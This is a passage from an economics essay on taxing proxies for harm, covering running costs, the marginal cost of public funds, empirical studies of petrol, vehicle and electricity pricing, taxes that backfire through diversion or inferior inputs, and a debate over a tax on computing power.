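A levy has to gain more than it costs to run. Officials must measure the proxy, firms must keep records, and both sides pay lawyers when they disagree about the bill. At its best rate, a levy beats no tax if

share of gain captured × ideal gain > running cost

In the example, the ideal gain is 58.5, so a levy that costs 20 to run must capture at least 34% of it. The first proxy's gain of 53.9 exceeds the running cost, but the second's gain of 18 does not. If every developer did ten times as much harm, the ideal gain would be a hundred times larger, and capturing 0.34% of it would be enough. But if the original three developers responded to price only a tenth as strongly, the ideal gain would be 5.85, and even a perfect tax on harm would gain less than the 20 it cost to run.

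How closely a proxy must track harm depends on the size of the harm, how much taxpayers respond and what the tax costs to run, so no single minimum correlation applies to every proxy. Taxing a weak proxy can be better than no tax when the harm is very large, even though taxing a strong proxy for a small harm can be worse.

Running costs also set a lower limit on the rate. With the first proxy and a running cost of 20, the levy beats no tax only at rates between about 0.35 and 3.02. A very low levy does worse than no tax because it costs nearly as much to collect as a full one and changes very little.

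The same reasoning applies to a choice between two levies. An equal charge on the three developers gains 37.5, so measuring the first proxy is worthwhile if it adds no more than 16.4 to running costs. Jacobsen and colleagues note that their method can similarly bound the extra cost at which a cruder policy becomes better.

Governments can reduce a tax's running costs by exempting small taxpayers. The UK government's *Digital services tax review report* explains that the tax, which applies to the revenue of large digital businesses, has a narrow base and revenue thresholds to keep compliance costs in proportion to the tax paid. Each business group files one return a year.

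An exemption may or may not weaken the correction, depending on which developer it exempts. Suppose the three developers are equally active, so that a threshold exempts the one with the lowest proxy content. With the first proxy, this is A, which the levy was overcharging. Exempting A raises the share of gain captured from 92% to 97%, at a slightly higher levy rate. With the second proxy, the exempt developer is C, which does most of the harm, and the share falls from 31% to 7%.

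Polinsky and Shavell (1982), in *Pigouvian Taxation with Administrative Costs*, find that running costs can also raise or lower the best rate, depending on who bears them and whether they grow with the tax collected. The table gives their results for an activity that does $5 of harm per unit.

| Who bears the cost | Fixed cost for each firm taxed | Cost that grows with the tax collected |
|---|---|---|
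| Government | Best tax is above $5 ($9.88 if the cost is $50 a firm) | Best tax may be above or below $5 ($6.67 or $1.09 if the cost is 50 cents per dollar collected) |
| Firms | Best tax is $5 | Best tax is below $5 ($4.00 if the cost is 50 cents per dollar collected) |

When the government pays a fixed cost to tax each firm, a higher tax saves money by driving out firms that gain almost nothing from the activity. When firms pay that cost themselves, those with little to gain leave without a higher tax, so the tax only has to cover the harm.

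The results are less clear when the government bears a cost that grows with the amount collected. A higher rate reduces revenue, and so saves administrative costs, if firms respond strongly, but a lower rate does so if they respond weakly. The figures of $6.67 and $1.09 come from different assumptions about how firms benefit from the activity. When firms bear the cost instead, they already cut back to avoid some of it, and the government can save more by charging a little less than the harm.

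### The value of the revenue

So far we have counted the tax payments only as transfers. They add to the gain if the treasury can use the money to cut other taxes that do damage, such as an income tax, which discourages some worthwhile work. *Second-Best Optimal Emission Pricing* (McKitrick 2024) describes the standard measure of this damage, the marginal cost of public funds. If that cost is 1.3, people lose $130 when the government raises another $100.

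Each $100 of levy revenue that replaces income tax saves people $30. But the levy also raises prices and so lowers what a day's pay will buy, which discourages work in the same way as the income tax. Replacing income tax therefore makes it easier for a levy to beat no tax only if the saving is larger than the loss from discouraging work.

If the government does not use the revenue to cut other taxes, nothing offsets the side effect. Even a very low levy can then do damage unless the harm exceeds a threshold. McKitrick cites estimates from the 1990s that a policy to reduce carbon dioxide emissions without raising revenue would make Americans better off only if a ton did more than $50 of harm. The threshold for sulphur dioxide was $100.

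A levy can also pass the test on its revenue alone if the money pays for something valuable enough, such as AI oversight, which Faivre and Cen consider short of both funds and technical staff. The levy would then have to be compared with other taxes as a way of raising the money.

Economists disagree about whether a corrective tax should be lower when public funds are costly to raise. One side follows a result Agnar Sandmo published in 1975, that the best rate is the harm divided by the marginal cost of public funds. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $33 of harm and the marginal cost of funds is 1.3, the rule gives a tax of about $25. McKitrick defends this rule and complains that textbooks and official estimates ignore it. The rule implies that countries with different tax systems should charge different prices for the same global harm.

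Jacobs and de Mooij (2015) reject the adjustment in *Pigou meets Mirrlees*, although de Mooij had helped to establish it in an earlier paper. They object that the models behind it assume identical households. If everyone were identical, the government could raise all its money by charging each person the same fixed sum, which discourages no work, and would not need an income tax. Real governments tax income because earnings differ and they want to redistribute. In a well-designed tax system, the damage done by the last dollar of income tax equals the value of the redistribution it pays for, so the marginal cost of public funds is 1 and the corrective tax should stay at $33. The tax should be lower if a government redistributes more than it should by its own values, because the marginal cost is then above 1, and higher if it redistributes too little.

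Recent estimates for American carbon taxes support the view that the adjustment is small. In *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?*, Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025) estimate the full harm from household energy and petrol at about 40 cents per dollar spent, assuming $200 of harm per ton of carbon dioxide. The best single rate is 0.2 cents lower. A larger departure would be justified if people on high and low incomes had different tastes for these goods, because the tax would then redistribute in a way that an income tax cannot. Craig, Lloyd and Moore conclude from spending records and a survey that asked people what they would buy with more money that most of the difference in spending comes from income rather than taste.

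Douenne, Hummel and Pedroni (2026) also find in *Optimal Fiscal Policy in a Climate-Economy Model with Heterogeneous Households* that the damage done by other taxes has a negligible effect on the best carbon tax. They would use about half the revenue to reduce that damage and half to increase payments to households. Douenne, Dyrda and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimal Climate Policy with Incomplete Markets* that the result holds when workers face income risks they cannot insure against.

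These studies concern a harm that governments can tax almost directly, but the gain formula suggests that the dispute also matters little for a proxy levy. If the adjustment is wrong, an authority that divides its rate by 1.3 loses about 5% of the levy's largest possible gain. If the adjustment is right and the authority ignores it, the rate is 30% too high and the loss is 9%. By comparison, the choice between the two proxies changes the share of the gain captured by 61 percentage points for the three developers.

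## How much of the possible gain have taxes on fuel, cars and electricity captured?

Researchers cannot observe deadweight loss directly, so they use simulations to estimate the share of the possible gain that a proxy tax captures. They measure the harm from individual cars or appliances, estimate how people respond to prices, and simulate the market under the proxy tax and under an ideal one. The results depend on the model and on whether the comparison starts from no tax, the existing tax or a uniform one. The richest data are on petrol taxes in California, where the state records the exhaust emissions and odometer readings of millions of cars.

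### Petrol and exhaust fumes

In much of California, a car six or more years old must pass a smog check every two years. The garage records the odometer reading and the concentration of nitrogen oxides, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in the exhaust. *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018) uses these records to examine how well a petrol tax would work as a tax on the three pollutants. The 2013 version, *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, draws on roughly 120 million inspections from 1998 onwards.

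Knittel and Sandler calculated each car's average daily distance and average fuel cost per mile between two inspections. Petrol rose from about $1.35 to $3.20 a gallon during these years. They compared each car with itself at different dates, which removes lasting differences between cars. When fuel cost per mile rose by 10%, the average car covered about 1.5% fewer miles. The quarter of cars that emitted the most nitrogen oxides covered 2.9% fewer, while the cleanest quarter covered slightly more. A car in the dirtiest quarter emitted about ten times as much per mile as one in the cleanest. The pattern is almost the same for the other two pollutants, according to Knittel and Sandler's online appendix.

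Age explains part of the gap, because older cars are dirtier and their owners respond more to fuel prices, but most of the gap remains among cars of similar age. Some households with two cars leave the less efficient one at home when petrol is expensive, and people in richer areas respond a little less, but neither explains the whole gap.

Diamond's rule gives more weight to sources that respond more, which here raises the best rate above the average harm. In 1998 the three pollutants caused an average of 61 cents of harm per gallon, and the best single rate was 86 cents. In every year from 2002 on, the best rate was at least 50% above the average harm.

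Setting the best rate makes little difference, though. Averaged over 1998 to 2008, a tax equal to the average harm would have removed 27% of the deadweight loss, and the best rate would have removed 30%. The small difference follows from the loss formula, in which a tax at two-thirds of the best rate still achieves 89% of the best rate's gain. The share of the loss removed is less than a third in the 2018 article, and in the 2013 version it falls below a quarter in the second half of the period.

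The share is low because most cars are fairly clean and a few are very dirty. A tax equal to the average harm therefore overcharges more than 72% of cars, and the higher rate overcharges even more. When every unit contains the same amount of the proxy, as every gallon does, the share of gain captured is 1 / (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of harm divided by its mean. Using a simplified version of their model and a standard distribution with a long tail of very dirty cars, Knittel and Sandler get a share of 23%, which corresponds to a c of about 1.8. Taking the dirtiest 1% of cars off the road would raise the share from 30% to 38%, and removing the dirtiest quarter would raise it to 58%.

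They also tested petrol taxes whose rate varies with where the car is or how old it is.

| Petrol tax, set at the best rate for each group | Share of deadweight loss removed |
|---|---|
| One rate for the whole state | 30% |
| A rate for each county | 35% |
| A rate for each age of car | 66% |
| A rate for each age of car in each county | 73% |

A gram of pollution does far more damage in some counties than in others, but varying the tax rate by county adds only 5 percentage points to the share of the possible gain captured. Varying it by the car's age adds 36 points, because age predicts which cars are dirty. A tax collected at the petrol pump can't vary with the car's age, so Knittel and Sandler suggest charging owners at the smog check for the miles driven since the last check.

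These shares concern local air pollution alone. Knittel and Sandler in effect assume that existing fuel taxes already cover the other harms of driving. If the new tax also covers climate damage, it performs much better, because every gallon releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide. Once a gallon does more than about 20 cents of climate damage, a uniform petrol tax removes most of the combined deadweight loss. If the climate damage is $1 a gallon, the tax removes about 80%.

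Drivers of dirty cars respond more strongly to fuel prices, which also reduces the net loss to society from a tax aimed at carbon. Knittel and Sandler simulated an extra tax of $1 a gallon from 1998. On average, the benefits of cleaner local air offset about 85% of the loss from reduced driving. If all drivers had responded alike, the benefits would have offset only 42%.

### Taxing the car as well as the fuel

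A government can also tax features of the car. Fullerton and West (2010), in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, calculated how close combinations of taxes and subsidies come to an ideal tax on emissions. They took 1,261 people and their cars from a 1994 American survey of household spending, and matched the cars to 342 that California's air regulator had tested. They used the tests to estimate how emissions and fuel economy depend on a car's engine size and age. They then inferred each person's tastes from their purchases, and simulated what kind of car each would drive, and how far, under different taxes.

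| Best combination of taxes and subsidies | Share of the ideal tax's gain |
|---|---|
| Petrol tax alone | 62% |
| Subsidy for newer cars alone | 20% |
| Subsidy for larger engines alone | 0.3% |
| Petrol tax and newer-car subsidy | 71% |
| All three | 71% |

The petrol tax is 29 cents a gallon on its own and 27 cents when combined with the other policies. Under the combined policies, the owner of a brand-new car receives about $80 a quarter and the owner of a 14-year-old car receives $3. The best policy on engine size is also a subsidy, even though larger engines pollute more per mile. Larger engines burn more fuel, so each mile costs more and people drive less, which slightly outweighs the extra pollution.

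A petrol tax alone cuts average driving from 3,686 to 2,630 miles a quarter and emissions by 29%. The ideal tax cuts emissions by 43%, but average driving falls only to 2,850 miles. It gives owners of dirty cars the strongest reason to drive less, and people who drive a lot the strongest reason to buy a cleaner car. The petrol tax makes many people give up journeys that did little harm.

Taxing more things does not help much if the authority sets the rates badly. If it calculated all three rates as though everyone were the average driver, it would capture 61.5% of the possible gain, slightly less than a petrol tax alone would capture at its best rate.

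Fullerton and West's 62% is about twice Knittel and Sandler's 30%, although both start from no tax on the pollution. Halving drivers' assumed response to prices lowers the 62% only to 58%, much as the loss formula would suggest, so the higher figure doesn't come from assuming a strong response.

The more likely reason for Fullerton and West's higher figure is that they assigned each car the emissions predicted by its engine size and age. This leaves out the large differences between similar cars. Among 2001 four-door Toyota Corollas tested in 2009, Knittel and Sandler found that the standard deviation of carbon monoxide emissions was 36% of the mean. Knittel and Sandler's lower figure is therefore more credible for the Californian cars they studied. Even that figure may be too high, because neither study could observe how people drove. Fullerton and West cite evidence that aggressive driving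 can raise a car's carbon monoxide emissions almost twentyfold, so a tax on true emissions would probably gain more than either study's benchmark.

### Petrol and distance driven

Congestion and accidents depend on how far people drive rather than how much fuel they burn. *Does Britain or The United States Have the Right Gasoline Tax?* (Parry and Small, 2005) compared a tax on fuel with a tax on miles. In its central estimates for the United States, an extra mile does 3.5 cents of harm through congestion, 3 cents through accidents and 2 cents through local air pollution. Each gallon burned does another 6 cents of harm through climate change.

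Drivers can respond to a petrol tax by buying more efficient cars instead of driving less, which saves petrol but does not reduce congestion or other harms that depend on distance. Parry and Small estimate that only about 40% of the fall in petrol use comes from less driving. On their figures, the driving done on each gallon causes roughly $1.90 of distance-related harm, but each gallon saved because of the tax avoids only about 77 cents.

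"Does Britain or the United States Have the Right Gasoline Tax?" (Parry and Small, 2005) estimates that the best petrol tax was $1.01 a gallon in the United States and $1.34 in Britain. The actual taxes were about 40 cents and $2.80. Raising the American tax to its best rate would produce a gain worth 7.4% of pre-tax spending on petrol. A tax on driving of about 15 cents a mile would produce nearly four times that gain. In Britain, replacing the petrol tax with a mileage tax that raised the same revenue would do more good than any change in the petrol tax rate.

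Compared with the existing 40-cent tax, the best American petrol tax would capture little more than a quarter of the gain from the best mileage tax. Mileage is itself a proxy, because a mile driven at rush hour delays more people than a mile driven at night. The petrol tax would therefore capture an even smaller share of the gain from ideal charges for each harm.

Other features of the comparison favour the mileage tax. Parry and Small count the benefit of raising revenue from something people barely cut back on, which accounts for 42% of the best American mileage rate. They also use a low value for climate damage. Jacobsen and colleagues use $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, or 35.5 cents a gallon. At the $200 a ton that Craig, Lloyd and Moore assume, the damage would be nearly $1.80 a gallon, so saving petrol through better fuel economy would be worth much more and the mileage tax's advantage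 would shrink.

Electric cars weaken the petrol tax further, since they add to congestion but burn no petrol. Suppose every mile does the same distance-related harm, all petrol cars use the same amount of fuel per mile, and all drivers respond equally. If a fraction s of miles is electric, the share formula implies that the best petrol tax captures 1 − s of the gain from a mileage tax. That is 80% when a fifth of miles are electric and 50% when half are. The best petrol tax rate doesn't change as s rises, because it depends only on petrol cars.

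This calculation assumes that nobody changes cars because of the tax. In practice, some drivers would switch to electric cars to avoid it and would cause as much congestion as before. For harm that depends on distance, this response lowers both the best tax rate and the gain. A mileage tax does not have this problem. Oregon and Utah have enrolled some drivers in mileage-tax programmes.

### Test errors, lifespans and the cost of electricity

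Jacobsen and colleagues applied their regression method to four policies. The table shows each policy's share of the possible gain over a uniform tax or price that is right on average. By this measure, a Californian petrol tax equal to the average harm for each age of car would capture 53% of the possible gain, compared with 66% if gains were measured from no tax.

| Policy | What the policy leaves out | Share of gain captured |
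|---|---|---|
| Fuel-economy rules based on an old laboratory test | Errors in the test | 97% |
| Fuel-economy rules based on official ratings | How long each model lasts | 29% |
| Higher electricity price from 2 to 6 p.m. | All other variation in cost | 4% |
| Electricity price for each combination of hour, weekday and month | Variation between days with the same price schedule | 43% |
| National refrigerator tax based on electricity use | Differences between regional power plants | 90–96% |

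American fuel-economy rules act like a tax on inefficient models and a subsidy for efficient ones. The government based them on a laboratory test from 1978, even after it introduced a more realistic test for consumer labels in 2008. Jacobsen and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings for a few hundred vehicles. The old test understated a vehicle's lifetime fuel cost by $1,700 on average, and the error ranged from $500 to $4,250. Rules based on the old test still capture 97% of the possible gain if the regulator corrects for the average error, because the test ranks vehicles in nearly the right order, with roughly the right gaps between them. Without that correction, the rules would be too lax and the loss could be substantial.

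Even an accurate fuel-economy rating doesn't measure how far a vehicle travels over its lifetime. Jacobsen and colleagues combined smog-check records with national registration data to estimate average lifetime mileage for each model. Vehicles with the same rating differ widely in how much petrol they burn over their lives, and the rating explains only 29% of the variation in lifetime carbon dioxide emissions. Other samples and ways of grouping models give figures between 17% and 34%. The rating explains 18% of the variation among cars alone and 12% among light trucks.

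Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that, for vehicles of model year 1990, an ideal tax on each model would have gained $3.5 billion over a uniform tax, and the best tax based on fuel economy would have gained $0.8 billion. These amounts depend on assumptions about how readily buyers switch models, but the fuel-economy tax's share of the ideal gain stayed between 19% and 27% under the several patterns of substitution they tried.

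It makes sense to charge more for a car that lasts longer, because two short-lived cars that together cover the same distance would pay the tax twice. A petrol tax avoids this problem, since owners keep paying for as long as they drive. A fuel-economy rating measures only how much petrol a car uses over a given distance, so it is a much poorer proxy for carbon dioxide than petrol itself.

Generating a unit of electricity costs much more at some hours than at others, so a flat price makes people use too much when it is expensive to generate and too little when it is cheap. The electricity case involves no harm to third parties, but the deadweight loss follows the same formula. Jacobsen and colleagues used wholesale prices for all 8,784 hours of 2012 from PJM, a power market covering all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Setting a different price for each hour of the day captures 13.5%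 of the gain from prices that follow costs hour by hour. Adding separate adjustments for the weekday and the month raises this to 21%. The most detailed schedule in their table still misses more than half of the gain, because prices fixed in advance cannot reflect conditions on a particular day.

The formula assumes that the cost of one more unit rises in a straight line with output, but in electricity generation that cost climbs steeply as plants near capacity. Jacobsen and colleagues checked the results against simulations using engineering data on power plants, and the simulated gains were generally within 10% of the regression figures.

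### Why some omissions cost more than others

The test errors reduce the gain only slightly because they are small compared with the real differences between vehicles, and the loss depends on the square of the error. Their randomness matters less. If the errors varied as much as true fuel consumption does, the rules would capture only half of the gain, even if the errors were random and averaged zero.

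A car's lifespan matters more because lifetime emissions are fuel use per mile multiplied by miles driven, and a tax based on only one of these produces large errors for whole groups of models. A petrol tax meant to correct for exhaust pollution also produces large errors, because the harm per gallon can be many times higher for an old car than for a new one.

An authority can sometimes correct a systematic omission by adding a variable to the tax base, as the results for the age of Californian cars show, but the variable must predict the missing part of the harm. Jacobsen and colleagues found that separate rules for cars and trucks barely improve the fuel-economy policy, because neither class consistently lasts longer at a given fuel-economy rating. Adding a vehicle's wheelbase and width raises the share of the possible gain captured to between 31% and 43%.

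A tax on refrigerators' electricity use can ignore a large, systematic difference in harm and still lose little of the possible gain. Generating a unit of electricity emits more carbon dioxide in some regions than in others because their power plants differ. Jacobsen and colleagues calculated emissions for 1,349 refrigerator models in each region. A national tax based only on electricity use explains 47% of the variation in emissions when they divide the country into three regions, and 24% when they divide it into eight. Under the usual interpretation of R², these figures would mean that the tax loses most of the gain.

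It actually captures 96% with three regions and 90% with eight. In a region with dirty power plants, the tax is too low on every refrigerator. But households' choice of model depends on the difference in tax between an efficient model and a wasteful one, and that difference is only moderately wrong. Nearly every American home has a refrigerator whatever the tax, so taxing all of them too little or too much hardly changes how many people buy. For an appliance that many households could do without, the loss would be larger, because people would buy too many in regions with dirty power and too few in regions with clean power.

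## When does taxing a related good or an input backfire?

A petrol tax set at its best rate is better than no tax, even where it captures less than a third of the possible gain. Some other proxy taxes raise total harm, and these do damage at every rate. This happens when people switch from the taxed good to something untaxed and more harmful, or when firms respond by switching to a dirtier method.

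### A test for a small tax

In an otherwise undistorted market, a very small tax does good only if it reduces total external harm. Its effect on society's net benefit, per 1 of tax, is

W′(0) = −Σⱼ hⱼ·Δxⱼ

where hⱼ is the harm per unit of activity j and Δxⱼ is the change in that activity that each 1 of tax causes. The sum covers every activity that changes, whether or not the government taxes it.

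Suppose a taxed activity does harm of 3 per unit and its untaxed substitute does harm of 5. Removing 100 units of the taxed activity avoids harm of 300. If 40 of those units reappear in the substitute, they add harm of 200, so total harm falls by 100. If 60 reappear, they add 300 and total harm does not change. The tax therefore reduces harm only if diversion, the share of the reduction in the taxed activity that reappears in the substitute, is below 3/5, or 60%.

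Diversion is a problem even well below that limit, because it lowers the best tax rate. If responses are the same at every rate and diversion is D, the best rate is 3 − 5D and the break-even rate is twice that. The last column of the table assumes that each 1 of tax removes one unit of the taxed activity.

| Diversion | Change in total harm per 100 units removed | Best rate | Break-even rate | Gain from a tax of 3 |
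|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −300 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 20% | −200 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 40% | −100 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 80% | +100 | subsidy of 1 | none | −7.5 |

If an authority set the tax equal to the harm caused by the taxed activity but ignored the substitute, society would be worse off once diversion to the substitute exceeded 30%.

If the substitute is already taxed, the test uses its harm minus that tax. A tax of 2 on the substitute would leave 3 of its harm untaxed, the same as for the other activity, so the new tax could backfire only if diversion exceeded 100%.

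Existing taxes can also work the other way. When the tax on a good exceeds the harm it causes, people already buy too little of it, and taxing something they use with it makes them buy even less. Murty and Russell (2002), in *Externality Policy Reform*, model an economy with ordinary taxes on goods and one good whose use harms other people. They find cases in which every small reform that helps someone and hurts no one requires more of the harmful good.

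*On green production taxes* (Calthrop, 2003) examines a tax on a polluting good that both households and firms use. Introducing the tax raises welfare if and only if it reduces pollution. This simple test holds when the government has set its other taxes on goods as well as it can, leaving pollution aside, and uses the new revenue to cut one of them.

### Taxing a complement or a substitute

Economists call a tax on the harmful good itself "direct" and a tax on a good that people use with it or instead of it "indirect". In *Externality-correcting Taxes and Regulation*, Christiansen and Smith (2009) describe a tax on motor fuel as a direct remedy for congestion, and a tax on urban parking or a subsidy for public transport as an indirect one. They add that the distinction is sometimes only between a close proxy and a weaker one.

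If the government cannot tax a harmful good, the best tax on a related good equals the harm from each unit of the harmful good times the number of those units people give up for each unit of the related good they give up. For a substitute, the best policy is a subsidy instead. Suppose a car trip does harm of 10, buses do none, and 30 of every 100 extra bus rides that a lower fare attracts replace car trips. The best subsidy is then 3 a ride. A subsidy of 6 would do no better than none, because most of the new passengers would be taking rides worth less to them than the rides cost to provide.

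Green and Sheshinski (1976), in *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, considered a government that can tax the harmful good, but only at a uniform rate. Even with this tax available, they constructed an example in which the best policy leaves the harmful good untaxed and works entirely through a related one.

Another invented example, a road network, shows how this can happen. Each city trip causes harm of 10 and each country trip causes none. For every 1 added to the cost of a trip, city drivers as a group take one fewer trip, and so do country drivers. All trips use the same amount of petrol, and everyone who drives into the city parks there. The best petrol tax is 5 a trip and captures half of the possible gain. A city parking charge of 10 captures all of it, because it falls on exactly the trips that do harm. Adding a petrol tax could only discourage harmless country driving.

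But the result is fragile. Suppose a third group drives through the city without parking, does as much harm per trip as the others, and responds as strongly as they do.

| Policy, at its best rates | Share of gain captured, no through traffic | Share of gain captured, with through traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol tax only | 50% (tax of 5) | 67% (tax of 6.67) |
| City parking charge only | 100% (charge of 10) | 50% (charge of 10) |
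| Both | 100% (petrol 0, parking 10) | 75% (petrol 5, parking 5) |

With through traffic, the parking charge on its own does worse than the petrol tax on its own, and the best policy uses both.

*Optimal Tax Rules, Pigou Taxation, and the "Double Dividend"* (Sempere, 2000) reports Green and Sheshinski's finding that the best policy can even subsidise a complement of the harmful good. For example, without through traffic, a petrol tax of 10 a trip combined with a subsidy of 10 for each parking ticket in the country would work as well as the city parking charge, provided the subsidy doesn't tempt anyone to park in the country merely to collect it. Subsidising a complement can encourage the harmful activity, but this subsidy encourages only the harmless driving that the petrol tax overcharges.

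Sandmo (1976) analysed a three-good version of the problem, in which Sempere notes that substitution between the goods matters a great deal. Balcer (1980) and Wijkander (1985) extended Green and Sheshinski's analysis. More generally, the test above implies that when the direct tax is already at its best rate, a small tax on a related good helps if it reduces the harmful activity mainly among people whose harm per unit exceeds the direct tax. The direct tax alone is enough if everyone does the same harm per unit or, as Green and Sheshinski note, if demand for the harmful good is unrelated to demand for anything else.

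An indirect tax backfires when the authority mistakes a substitute for a complement, and the same good can be both. Parking in the city centre is a complement to driving there, but parking at a suburban railway station is a substitute for it. A charge on every parking space in the region would lead some commuters to drive the whole way instead of taking the train.

### Aiming at the harm itself

Green and Sheshinski's result seems to conflict with the principle of targeting, that a government should correct a distortion with a tax aimed directly at it rather than by adjusting other taxes. Liu and Shiell (2011), in *Is There a Principle of Targeting in Environmental Taxation?*, trace the principle to a 1960 paper by Bhagwati and Johnson. Its main support in the theory of environmental taxes is the additivity property, from Sandmo's 1975 article. In Sandmo's model, a government must raise a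 fixed sum from taxes on goods, one of which pollutes. The harm appears only in the formula for the tax on the polluting good, as a term added to the one for raising revenue. The formulas for taxes on its complements and substitutes don't change.

Sandmo's result and Green and Sheshinski's conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different assumptions about harm. Sandmo assumed a single representative consumer, so every unit of the polluting good does the same harm and taxing the good taxes the harm directly. Green and Sheshinski allowed harm to vary between people, which makes the harmful good itself a proxy. City parking is a closer proxy for congestion than petrol is, at least where there is little through traffic, so taxing parking is consistent with targeting the harm. Cremer and Gahvari (2002) mention a related dispute about whether the principle of targeting the harm fails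 when the direct tax is more restricted than the indirect one.

Liu and Shiell reject the principle altogether. They point out that pollution affects the cost of raising public funds, and therefore the best tax on the clean good too. They also compare a uniform tax on all goods with an emissions tax when the government must raise a fixed sum using only one of them. The uniform tax is better unless the pollution does a lot of damage.

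Both findings depend on the need for revenue. When Liu and Shiell drop that requirement, the best emissions tax equals the harm, as Pigou proposed. The principle is a sound guide for taxes meant to correct harm, but it is less reliable when a tax has to raise revenue.

Taxing the harm directly costs more to administer than taxing a related good or an input. In *Choosing Corrective Pricing in the Presence of Other Distortions*, Smulders and Vollebergh (2024) compare taxes on emissions, inputs and outputs, accounting for administrative costs and each tax's effect on the others' bases. They find that input taxes are a poor substitute for emission taxes when inputs and emissions are only weakly linked and emissions are not too expensive to measure.

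### When the activity moves abroad

Relocation is another form of diversion, but the authority has to decide whose harm counts. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so emissions from a foreign plant should count in full. If the foreign plant is as dirty as the domestic one, total harm rises only if production grows more abroad than it falls at home. If the foreign plant does harm of 5 per unit and the domestic one 3, total harm rises once more than 60% of the lost production moves abroad. When the harm is local, as with noise, it leaves the taxing country when the factory does. The tax then reduces harm in that country however much production moves, although it may increase harm worldwide.

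Christiansen and Smith work through the case of shoppers who buy alcohol, tobacco or petrol across a border and consume it at home. Each unit does the same harm, e, wherever they bought it. The best tax, t, satisfies

(e − t) × fall in total consumption = t × rise in purchases abroad

The left side is the benefit of lower consumption, counting only the harm that the tax does not yet cover. The right side is waste, because a shopper will spend up to t a unit on travel and inconvenience to avoid a tax of t, and nobody gains from that expense. If diversion is D, the equation gives t = e × (1 − D), so harm of 3 a unit and diversion of 40% call for a tax of 1.80. The best rate stays above zero as long as the tax reduces total consumption.

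The waste from avoidance grows with the tax rate. Christiansen and Smith therefore find that when the harm is large, it is usually best to combine a moderate tax with regulation that makes the good less convenient to consume, wherever people bought it. For example, a ban on smoking in restaurants also applies to cigarettes from abroad. When the harm is small, the tax alone is better. Regulation alone is never best in their model, because even a mild rule places a real burden on users, while a very small tax places almost none. They concede that regulation alone could be best if a new tax is expensive to administer.

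Evidence about small taxes can mislead an authority that is planning a large one. Shoppers respond gradually as a tax rises, but a factory either moves or stays, so a low tax may cause no relocation and a slightly higher one may cause a great deal. The authority therefore needs to estimate the diversion at the rate it plans to charge.

### An output tax that increases the harmful input

Total harm can also rise without anyone switching products or crossing a border. Plott (1966), in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, considered a factory whose smoke comes from one of its inputs, such as fuel. Pigou and later writers had assumed that the corrective tax should fall on the factory's output. Plott argued that this is wrong except under rather restrictive conditions, and that the tax should fall on the smoke or, under certain conditions, on the input that generates it.

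A tax on output can backfire when the harmful input is inferior, meaning that a firm uses less of it as it produces more. Suppose a tile workshop can fire its tiles in a coal kiln at a cost of 6 a tile, or rent a gas kiln for 100 a week and pay 4 a tile. Gas is cheaper above 50 tiles a week. A workshop that sells 60 tiles pays 340 with gas, compared with 360 with coal, so it uses gas and burns no coal. If a tax on tiles cuts its sales to 40, coal costs 240 and gas 260, so the workshop switches to coal and starts producing smoke, even though it makes a third fewer tiles. A tax on coal of 1 for each tile fired would have made gas cheaper even at 40 tiles.

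Blair (1968), in *Inferior Inputs and External Effects*, gives the general argument for a firm that cannot influence prices. Let Q be its output, P the price of its product, x the amount of an input it uses and w the price of that input. Then

∂Q/∂w = −∂x/∂P

When the price of its product rises, a firm produces more and uses more of an ordinary input but less of an inferior one. A higher input price reduces output if the input is ordinary and increases output if it is inferior. A tax on output lowers the price the firm keeps, so the firm uses more of an inferior input.

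A tax on the input itself always reduces its use. If the input is inferior, the tax also raises the firm's output, because the firm moves to methods that suit a larger scale. The firm's profit still falls, and if all its competitors expand too, the product becomes cheaper.

It is unclear how often this happens, and Blair considers the practical importance of inferior inputs hard to assess. Blair shows that an input cannot be inferior if doubling all inputs always doubles output, or if using more of any input makes every other input more productive. The tile workshop does not meet the first condition because the rent on its gas kiln is fixed. Taxing the harmful input is still safer if officials can measure it as easily as output, although a tax on coal gives the workshop no reason to fit a filter.

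### Does taxing an input waste production?

A tax on one input leads firms to replace it with others that cost more to supply, so the economy produces less from the same resources. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that, under certain conditions, the best tax system doesn't distort production. It taxes what households buy and leaves the goods that firms buy from each other untaxed, which raises the same money without that waste.

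Brian Albrecht raises this objection to a tax on computing power in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), an article in the newsletter Economic Forces. Computing is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection, medical imaging and logistics, so a tax on it makes all of them more expensive. Albrecht compares the tax to a tariff on imported car parts, whose cost compounds as the parts move along the supply chain. He also draws a similar argument from research on capital taxes, since data centres are capital.

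Whether an input tax wastes production depends on whether the input does harm. Suppose a firm can do a job with an hour of machine time that costs 10 to supply, or with labour that costs 12. A tax of 4 on machine time makes the firm choose labour. If the machine is harmless, society spends 12 on a job that could have cost 10. If each hour of machine time causes 4 of harm to other people, the job costs society 14 by machine, and the switch to labour saves 2.

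Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem covers only the harmless machine. It concerns how best to raise revenue in an economy without external harm. It also assumes either that production has constant returns to scale or that the government taxes away all profits. Calthrop derives the theorem as a special case of a more general rule, in which the best tax on the production of a polluting good is

τ = γ / λ

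where γ is the harm per unit and λ is the marginal cost of public funds. If γ is zero, so is the tax, as Diamond and Mirrlees found. If γ is positive, the best system taxes the input even though firms buy it from each other. Economists still disagree about whether to divide by λ, but neither side of that dispute concludes that the tax should be zero. The research on capital taxes likewise concerns how to raise revenue, so it doesn't rule out charging for harm either.

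Albrecht's point about supply chains has different implications for a corrective tax. In Calthrop's model, the tax raises each product's price in proportion to the total amount of the polluting good used to make it and its components. If every unit of that good does the same harm, this is what a corrective tax should do, since buyers then pay for the harm caused in making each product. Prices would rise too much only if firms along the chain added a percentage margin to the tax.

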